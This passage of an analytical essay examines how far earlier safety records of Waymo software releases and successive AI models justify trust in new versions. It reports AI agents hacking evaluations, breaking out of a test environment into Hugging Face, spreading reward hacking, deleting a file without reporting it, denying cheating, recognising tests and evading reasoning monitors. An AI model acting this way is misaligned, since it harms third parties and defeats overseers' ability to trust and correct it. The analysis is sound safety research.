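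The combined figure is a poor way to spot a bad release. Waymo drove about 92 million miles in its four oldest markets in the first half of 2026, or about 15 million a month. A release that drove all the miles in these markets for two months would account for about a ninth of the total. If its rate of serious crashes were ten times the average, it would have about three more serious crashes than expected. The combined rate would double, but Waymo would still report a reduction of about 90%.

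At this pace, Waymo could also judge some outcomes without pooling. If a release has no serious-injury crashes in 14 million miles, or about a month of driving, the rule of three puts its rate below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles with 95% confidence. If it has one such crash, it needs about 23 million miles, or six weeks. Waymo says more mileage will make it possible to study shorter periods. It says it still doesn't have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, even when it combines them all.

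### A release that added a fault

In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict the behaviour of other road users. After the software reached most of the fleet in mid-September, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while children could still be crossing. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. An older feature made the cars avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could determine that a car was blocking the school bus and should move.

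The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, although Waymo had already driven more than 56 million driverless miles. The fault arose only from the combination of old and new code, so more driving with the earlier software could not have revealed it. Waymo found it by investigating a rise in one type of event, and could trace it to one release because it knew which software each car was running. The behaviour led to 12 citations and no collisions, so it did not affect Waymo's crash statistics.

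Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17 to stop them from illegally passing school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that the changes made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The NTSB later opened an investigation into incidents in Austin, including two in January 2026. The new incidents show why an assessor shouldn't assume that a repaired version is free of the fault, though they don't show that the repair made the cars worse.

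A second recall involved a change of use, from surface streets to freeways. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added new precautions. On May 18, seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so its excellent results were not evidence about freeway construction zones. The mistake resembles the one with Ariane 5, although Waymo doesn't claim that its surface-street figures apply to freeways.

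### What critics say about updates

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving car safety, objects to using total mileage as proof of safety. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, he calculated that Waymo would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to match average human drivers, which would take about 20 years at 50,000 paid rides a week. Even that estimate assumed "software updates never create a new defect". At the pace of early 2026, Waymo would drive that distance in about 20 months. This growth largely resolves his concern about time, but the school-bus recall supports his objection about updates.

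Phil & Junko on AV Safety's *Weekly News*, a newsletter that Koopman co-writes, argues that Waymo has tried a quick fix three times, for school buses, flooded roads and construction zones, and that each time further incidents led to a recall. Waymo responded to the latest criticism by saying it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and notified regulators itself. These cases have the same limitation as the famous accidents, because the newsletter doesn't count the fixes that worked.

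Waymo's overall crash rate could keep falling even if a release handles school buses worse than the one before, so Zhao and colleagues warn against relying on the trend. They suggest gaining confidence in each update through measures such as intensive simulation before release, libraries of tests that repeat old situations, and limits on how the machine-learning components are retrained.

The paper also calculates how much driving a small doubt about an update can add. Suppose an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. Given a strong prior belief in the quality of its engineering, this is just enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. The next table shows how many miles the new version must drive without a death to reach the same confidence, and how long that would take at Waymo's pace in early 2026.

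| Confidence that the update is no worse | Miles the new version needs | Time at 15 million miles a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | None |
| 99% | 19 million | About 5 weeks |
| 80% | 170 million | About 11 months |

If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, a company could collect the required miles before the next major release. At 80% confidence, the company would probably have replaced the software several times before it finished. The requirement is then even higher than the 69 million miles for the old version, because the assessor had a strong prior belief about the old version's engineering and has only the weaker claim of "no worse" for the new one.

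### Miles without version numbers

Insurers need to estimate the risk of a new release or a new city before it has a record. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied partial pooling to this problem, using 648 Waymo crashes, most of them minor, from June 2025 to April 2026. The crash rate ranged from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. Because there were crashes to count, Jang could show that complete pooling across cities was wrong. When Jang predicted each city's crashes from the other three, a single pooled rate did far worse than models that let cities differ.

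Even so, experience in four cities is little help in predicting the crash rate in a fifth. Before any local driving, Jang's 95% interval for Miami runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold range. Jang had already narrowed the prior for the spread between cities because a standard prior gave intervals covering several orders of magnitude.

The model also estimates an effect for each of three software versions, but much less reliably. The most common version appears to have about 14 times the crash rate of the version before it. Jang had crash counts for each version but estimated mileage only by city, so a version could look dangerous because it drove most of the miles. This probably also explains why the model's median predictions for three new cities, between 0.7 and 1.2 crashes per million miles, are well below the rate in even the safest existing city.

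Independent researchers agree that Waymo's overall record is good. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. But the institute's president said the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Waymo's public downloads give miles by location but not by software release, so outsiders can calculate the pooled rate but can't check whether the newest release is better or worse than the one it replaced.

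## How much dangerous capability and misbehaviour change between AI generations

Outsiders can learn more about individual AI models than about individual releases of Waymo's software, because government institutes and private companies run the same tests on successive models. The results show how much those models differ in the abilities and behaviour that testers can measure, but they can't establish how often a model will cause a serious incident.

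The tests measure two different things. *Capability* is what a model could do if it tried, and *propensity* is how often it tries. For incidents in which an AI agent acts without permission, the hazard is a product of four factors:

λ = n × p × s × c.

Here n is the number of opportunities per unit of exposure, p is the chance that the agent attempts the harmful action when it has an opportunity, s is the chance that safeguards fail to stop the attempt, and c is the chance that an unstopped attempt succeeds. The growth ratio r is the product of the factors by which these four change. If c quadruples, p halves, s stays the same and customers give the agent twice as many opportunities, r is 4. If the incident is a crime that someone commits with the model's help, p also depends on how often users ask for such help and how often the model refuses.

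### From no successes to success in every run

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a large change in capability between successive OpenAI models. The institute, a British government body, asked three models to break into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. It had not planted a weakness for them to find. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

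| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to limit hacking by the public versions. The network had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login details but in effect started with a foothold inside the company. The results therefore don't show how often either Astra model could break into a real company, but they still allow a comparison between the models if all three had the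 same head start.

Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had 12 attempts and failed them all. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is then 22%, while GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes give a lower bound of 76%. These bounds imply that the success rate rose by a factor of at least 3.4. The data don't put an upper limit on the factor, because Sol's true rate could be arbitrarily close to zero.

Pooling would have produced a very poor forecast. An assessor who assumed that the two models had the same success rate, with a flat prior on that rate, would have given GPT-6 Astra about one chance in 2.5 million of succeeding in all 11 runs. More testing of Sol would have made the forecast worse, because each further failure would have lowered the estimate for Astra too, although the two models' rates differed.

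Sol's score of zero also depends on how the test was set up. A model can score zero even if it nearly finishes a long task, and Thesis9 reports that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. At least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have been failures under a 40-hour limit.

### Progress before the first success

Partial scores can warn of growing capability before any model completes a task. The AI Security Institute tested several successive Claude models from Anthropic on an easier simulated attack, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished it in 10 runs but completed 16 steps on average. The later Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 runs.

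Counting only finished attacks would have given zero for every Claude model up to and including Opus 4.6. Even the change from 0 to 3 successes in 10 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But Opus 4.6 already completed well above zero steps on average, which showed that it was partway to finishing the attack.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview, still under the same name, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. Chance could explain the rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones. But a developer that reset its count of incident-free exposure only when a model's name changed would have pooled the two checkpoints' exposure without checking whether they were alike.

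Capability also grows unevenly. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, judged GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a much larger gain for the next model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 4.5 |
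| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.0 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | Undefined |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 2.2 |

FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, while CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out an attack from planning to completion. A trend fitted to the step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol would have predicted almost no growth. Even with both results for the next step, an assessor could choose any ratio from 2 to 4.5. The elite challenges, which are closest to the most serious incidents, give no ratio because neither model solved one.

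These figures are evidence against complete pooling for incidents that require hacking skill, and against a trend model that assumes the same growth at every release.

### Propensity has moved in both directions

A more capable model doesn't necessarily misbehave more often, but a later model did in a 2025 chess experiment by Palisade Research. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes the experiment, in which models played against a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of its runs. The later o3 hacked it in 88% and never won fairly.

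Misbehaviour fell between two more recent OpenAI models on a different test. OpenAI used lessons from the Hugging Face break-in to build an evaluation in which models face difficult or impossible tasks. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the targets it had permission to attack in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

These results don't settle whether GPT-6 Astra is less hazardous than Sol. Suppose Astra's zero came from 100 cases, so that the 95% upper bound on p is 3%. Propensity would then have fallen by a factor of at least 16. If Sol's success rate at breaking into a network was 22% and Astra's is close to 100%, the product of p and c fell to about a quarter of its old value or less. If Sol's success rate was 1%, the product could have risen about sixfold. The two tests involve different tasks, so this is only an illustration, but zero successes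 for an older model make the change in hazard hard to estimate even when there is good evidence about propensity.

The test may also have resembled the problems OpenAI was trying to fix. If a developer studies an incident, trains a new model and then tests it on a similar situation, it learns whether the fix worked there, but less about other situations. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

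OpenAI also changed its safeguards before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It introduced stricter isolation, began monitoring everything its agents did, including their written reasoning, and required an alignment evaluation before internal use. It also trained the model to resist *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. These changes may lower s as well as p. They also mean that GPT-5.6 Sol's operating record comes from a different combination of model and safeguards than GPT-6 Astra's.

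Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of the next update, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

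GPT-6.1 Astra has no public operating record, so an assessor who studied only released models would miss this evidence that an update can make behaviour worse. However, the tests kept the model from customers. If a developer consistently stops its worst models, the ones it releases should differ less than the ones it trains, which strengthens the case for treating the released models as a family. But the developer would have to show that its tests detect the kind of behaviour that leads to serious incidents.

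OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, but extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduced these omissions.

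Whether GPT-6.2 Astra is "no worse" than GPT-6 Astra therefore depends on the type of incident. An assessor might be more confident of improvement on unauthorised actions than on damage that continues because an agent didn't report a problem. An overall alignment score would hide this difference.

### Cheating rates within each developer's line

Gray Swan, a security startup, tests models from several developers on the same tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary work. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte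 file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The table combines the tracker's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test.

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
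| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Most of these comparisons are between models that a developer sells at the same time. On these few figures, OpenAI's two models are similar, as are Anthropic's, but Google's differ. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Gray Swan dates its reports on them only six days apart. A shared version number is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally prone to misbehave, and an assessor should treat Hydrogen and Neon as separate generations.

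Google's line is also the only one in the table that spans two major versions. The rate falls almost eightfold from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon. Some of that difference may come from comparing different kinds of model, because Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper ones. Comparing successive Flash models would separate the effect of a new generation from the effect of size.

If the fall in cheating were real and nothing else had changed, one unit of exposure on Gemini 3.8 Flash would count for as much as almost eight on Neon for incidents that begin with cheating. A developer needs this kind of measurement to claim that its older models were more hazardous. The developer would also have to show that cheating by Neon is no more likely to end in serious harm than cheating by Gemini 3.8 Flash, because a stronger model with wider permissions could cheat an eighth as often and still do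 more damage overall.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. The report found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. OpenAI has said that Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved.

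A count of earlier models' break-ins at other companies probably could not have given a warning. If the count was zero before July, that could have been because earlier models were unwilling to attack another company, unable to do it, or never in a position to try.

Tests of cheating gave a better warning. In Palisade's chess experiment a year earlier, models that couldn't win by permitted means had looked for other ways to win. That result showed what kind of behaviour to expect, but an assessor couldn't have used it to estimate how likely a break-in was. The agents in July were much more capable than o3, and they could work together.

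*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how contact with cheating agents affects other agents, using 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

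The difference between 2% and 44% appeared without a new model generation. An incident-free record from agents that work alone may therefore be weak evidence about the same agents in a group, and a developer that starts selling teams of agents should consider resetting its incident-free count.

Contact between agents also makes exposure harder to measure. A developer might reasonably count 1,200 agent-hours if 1,200 isolated agents each work for an hour. But if the agents share a message board and one agent's idea can draw in 700 others, that hour is closer to a single trial. Salako and Zhao modelled this kind of clustering for software. The agents' isolation, which would have justified counting them separately, had failed before anyone outside noticed an attack.

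A smaller episode suggests that test conditions can contribute to misbehaviour. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into a simulated network in another AI Security Institute test. The institute had given the agents live internet access without explicitly telling them how they could use it, and it identified this as a possible cause. It kept internet access off in the Zero Energy test, which made that test safer but also removed the opportunity for this kind of incident. The lack of such an incident therefore doesn't show whether the Astra models would have stayed within bounds if they had been given access.

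### When the test changes the answer

A growth ratio calculated from test results can mislead if the two generations were tested under different conditions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs with the ordinary prompt and 8.5% with the strictest warning, although for four models a warning made cheating more common. If an older model were tested with the strictest warning and a newer one with the ordinary prompt, an assessor could find a roughly fourfold rise in cheating even if both models would behave identically under the same prompt.

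The thoroughness of the audit matters just as much. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of the runs that passed under the ordinary prompt. An earlier NIST check of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, found it in 0.3%. The two figures cover different runs and have different denominators, so they don't directly measure the audits' accuracy. Still, a low recorded rate for an older model may mean that nobody checked its logs closely.

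Developers can't rely on models to report their own misconduct. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. If a new generation is less forthcoming, its record can look cleaner even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose monitoring misses 20% of an older model's incidents and 60% of a newer one's. If both models are used equally and cause incidents at the same rate, the newer one would appear to have half as many.

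Newer models also increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra found that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Suppose two generations both misbehave in 10% of ordinary tasks but never when they recognise a test. If the older one recognises 20% of tests and the newer one 60%, their measured rates are 8% and 4%. The developer would then estimate r as 1/2 when it is really 1, and would give its older exposure twice the weight it should.

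Measuring behaviour in real use avoids some of these problems but introduces others. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users of misbehaving AI agents. A language model classified 121 of them (3.4%) in the most serious category, irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified and come from an unknown number of tasks.

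A developer therefore can't use the 3.4% to convert a cheating rate into a rate of serious incidents. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a trivial shortcut, which would make the serious share too high, but companies may keep their worst incidents private, which would make it too low. The data include nothing close to a catastrophe, so even a developer that knew exactly how often each of its models cheats would have no measured probability that a cheat causes one.

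## How AI developers and regulators use earlier models' records

AI developers can't yet measure how often misbehaviour by their models would lead to a catastrophe, so they have to justify new releases in other ways, such as citing experience with earlier models. Anthropic has set out this argument at length in its risk reports. It describes the resulting risk in words such as "very low" rather than as a rate per task or per year, but each version of the argument implies a rule for how much an older model's record should count.

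### From one Claude model to the next

In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage an organisation that used it, and set conditions under which its conclusions would cover later models. The assessment applied in full to any model that met the conditions, and Anthropic had to start again for any that didn't. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the extension to future models as a separate claim. Anthropic left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's use after its release, so very little of what it carried over came from the model's operating record.

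In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used earlier models' operating record to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 had no "coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently across many situations. Customers had used the earlier models widely, sometimes for high-stakes work, and Anthropic would have expected to see warning signs if any of those models had such goals. It saw none, and concluded that its development process tends to produce models without such goals. Because Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and capability, Anthropic reasoned that it was probably safe in this respect too.

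This is partial pooling, because the earlier records support a belief about what the process produces, and the new model is another product of that process. Anthropic warned that this reasoning is "not a fully general form of argument" and can't show in advance that all its future models will be safe. It works only if the company has experience with a model that had similar training, was not dramatically less capable than the new one, and gave no significant warning signs while people were actively looking for them.

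Anthropic also described two ways the argument could fail even between similar models. Someone could tamper with the training data, which might change a model's goals without changing its capability. A model could also behave well for many months after release to avoid getting caught. Anthropic thought the second case very unlikely for models at that capability level, because it would have expected some intermediate failures first.

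The number of earlier models limits how much this argument can prove. Anthropic lists 17 models older than Opus 4.6. If all 17 were harmless, the next one would have an 18/19, or 95%, chance of being harmless under the model of perfect and imperfect products with a uniform prior. If only Opus 4.5 is similar enough to count, the chance is 67%. Neither figure would justify calling the risk very low. Anthropic combined the record with tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour and evidence that the model couldn't hide bad goals from those tests, and said that none of these was sufficient by itself.

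Two months later Anthropic had a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave the argument from earlier models "less overall weight" because the jump in capability was larger than those between previous releases. This amounts to discounting the older exposure, although Anthropic didn't say by how much. It judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". If that is right, the growth ratio r is above 1 and complete pooling would understate the risk.

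Greater capability also makes a clean record harder to interpret. Anthropic believed that its earlier models were not good enough at deception to hide harmful goals reliably across so much use. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has such goals, and that it would show signs of them 95% of the time if it did. A record without any signs then lowers the chance to 0.6%. If a stronger model would show signs only half the time, an equally clean record lowers the chance only to about 5%.

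Anthropic (2026) revised the Mythos Preview document three days after publishing it. One change clarified that the section on future models discussed only risks from failures like those the company had found in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. A developer that has studied one kind of failure may be able to predict how it will develop, but learns little from that work about kinds that no model has yet shown.

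By August, Anthropic was citing experience with earlier models as one of four arguments that it had not missed severe misalignment. It acknowledged, as one limitation of its assessment, that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Such a change would undermine partial pooling, which relies on successive models being similar.

### Models that are no more capable

Anthropic uses a simpler argument when a new model is not its strongest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model. This is a no-worse-than claim about capability. If the strongest model can't carry out an attack, a weaker one probably can't either, so an assessment based on that inability also applies to weaker models, but not to stronger ones.

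The claim covers only capability, which is one of the factors that determine hazard. A weaker model may be more likely to misbehave, or more people may have access to it. In April, Anthropic's most capable model was Mythos Preview, which it had released only to certain customers. A less capable model on general sale would have far more opportunities to cause an incident.

Safeguards can also differ between models. In its February assessment of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic examined Opus 4.6, the most capable model with the company's stronger protections, and Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable with only the weaker ones. Assessing Opus 4.6 alone would not have been enough, because someone might get more help from a weaker model with fewer safeguards.

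Developers also apply evidence of danger from earlier models to new ones. Anthropic was somewhat uncertain about the biological risk from Claude Fable 5.1, and released it with the same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5. In 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, and did the same with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A developer that overestimates a new model's danger because of the last model's record will use safeguards it doesn't need, but underestimating the danger may harm other people.

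### An incident that took seven months to find

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, but the search missed some tests that had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among the missed tests. It had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

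The company therefore wrote its February report on Opus 4.6 without knowing about this incident. The incident doesn't directly contradict the report, which was mainly about whether the model had harmful goals of its own. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Still, the incident shows that a record can look clean for seven months because nobody has searched the right logs.

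Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others at least as serious. This search is much better evidence of a low count than the first, although it depends on the scan detecting every sign of internet access and on Claude recognising misconduct by other Claude models.

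Routine monitoring also had gaps. In February, Anthropic described an AI supervisor that checked the work of Claude's coding agent inside the company. For more than 90% of employees, it ran on at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands, and it caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. The supervisor might have had as little as a 9% chance of catching a harmful action that was visible only at the moment it happened. At 9%, the zero-incident bound would be 33/T instead of 3/T. The real chance was higher, because each check covered the agent's earlier actions in the same session, and employees, users and outside researchers also report problems.

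Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stresses that the models in these incidents were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that customers' versions have. An incident in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how often incidents occur among customers, but stronger evidence of what the model will try to do when nothing stops it. Anthropic raised its risk rating in August because of uncertainty after these incidents.

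### METR's agreement and its reason

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October 2026. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

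The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more for the next model than the agreement itself. Suppose earlier models had a million opportunities to cause a catastrophe and never did, which puts the 95% upper bound on their hazard at 3 per million opportunities. If only 1 in 1,000 of their attempts would have succeeded, that bound allows for attempts at up to 3 in every 1,000 opportunities. A successor that tried at that rate and succeeded 1 time in 10 would have a hazard of 300 per million, a hundred times the bound, because the low success rate that kept the earlier models' record clean would no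 longer apply.

Anthropic can reply that it looks for attempts as well as catastrophes. In the example, the older models would have made about 3,000 failed attempts, and good monitoring would have detected many of them. Besides citing limited capability, the company argued in its August report that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most other kinds of misalignment. If sound, these arguments could also apply to a more capable model.

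The disagreement is therefore largely about monitoring. If Anthropic would have noticed attempts, its clean record is some evidence of what its models are inclined to do, and part of that evidence applies to their successors. But if METR is right to doubt the monitoring, the record mostly reflects what the models were unable to do. The January incident supports METR's doubt, though it came from test logs rather than ordinary use.

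METR raised a related concern about AI that speeds up AI research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of this risk, which covered "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model", and did not think the original version adequately supported its conclusion. METR had extensive access to non-public data for the August report. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

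METR limits its conclusions to a stated date or period. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covers February 16 to March 16. Conclusions about that period require no assumptions about later models, but someone has to repeat the work when the models change.

### When a new model needs a fresh assessment

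Developers' safety frameworks include rules for deciding when an old assessment is no longer sufficient. Anthropic's October 2024 framework required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one. This meant at least a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which combines training computation with improvements in efficiency, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Because the comparison was with the last fully assessed model, two successive threefold increases, neither enough alone, would make a ninefold increase and trigger an assessment.

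Anthropic replaced that framework in February 2026. It now publishes a system card with each new model and expects to publish a risk report covering all its models every three to six months. A large jump in capability can lead to an earlier assessment, as with the Mythos Preview document, which came out less than two months after the February report.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 applied to every new frontier model the company planned to release. It also covered smaller updates that turned out unexpectedly capable, and changes in how people could use an existing model that meant the old assessment no longer reasonably applied. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 required a risk assessment before the first release of a new frontier model, and another for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

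These rules determine when developers must repeat tests, but not how much of an older model's incident-free exposure still counts. They also depend on tests that can detect a gain in capability. Axios reported that Anthropic was less confident in one of its August assessments of an unreleased model, Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvement. If an old model scores 98% on a test and a much stronger one scores 99%, the one-point gain gives developers no reason to run a fresh assessment.

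The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a no-worse-than rule that lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, separately for each kind of large-scale risk. Developers can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the code's publication or have gone through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other good reason to think its risk unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

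- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in its design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

The developer must also leave a margin of safety for measurement error and missing information.

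A developer that meets these conditions doesn't have to commission independent outside tests of the new model for that risk. If the conclusion holds for every risk it has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly updates that the code otherwise requires for its most capable models. It still has to identify the risks and run the benchmarks. The requirement that newer reference models complete the full process appears to prevent the drift seen in American medical devices.

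The code's rule suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. A new flagship model would normally fail the second condition, because developers build flagship models to score higher. But if the reference model already scores close to the maximum on a benchmark, the two models could get nearly the same score despite a large difference in ability, and the developer would need harder tests before relying on the comparison.

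Operating experience has a small role in the code's rule. A reference model doesn't need a minimum amount of use, and a long clean record doesn't excuse a more capable new model. An incident would matter because it could give the developer a reason to think the reference model's risk unacceptable. The rule also doesn't specify how sure the developer must be that the new model is no worse. The less sure an assessor is beforehand, the more evidence must come from the new version itself. In Zhao and colleagues' self-driving example, an assessor who was 99% sure beforehand needed 19 million clean miles from the new version, while one who was 80% sure needed 170 million.

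### Safety cases for models that change

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In traditional engineering, the argument stays largely settled until the next design change or certification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains that AI doesn't fit this pattern because developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it, and its behaviour can change with fine-tuning, prompts or the software around it.

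A supplier may change its model without notice, so a business that builds a product on that model might count a year of incident-free use as one record when it used three different models. To avoid this, the business would need to log the model version behind every task, or pay for a version that the supplier promises not to change.

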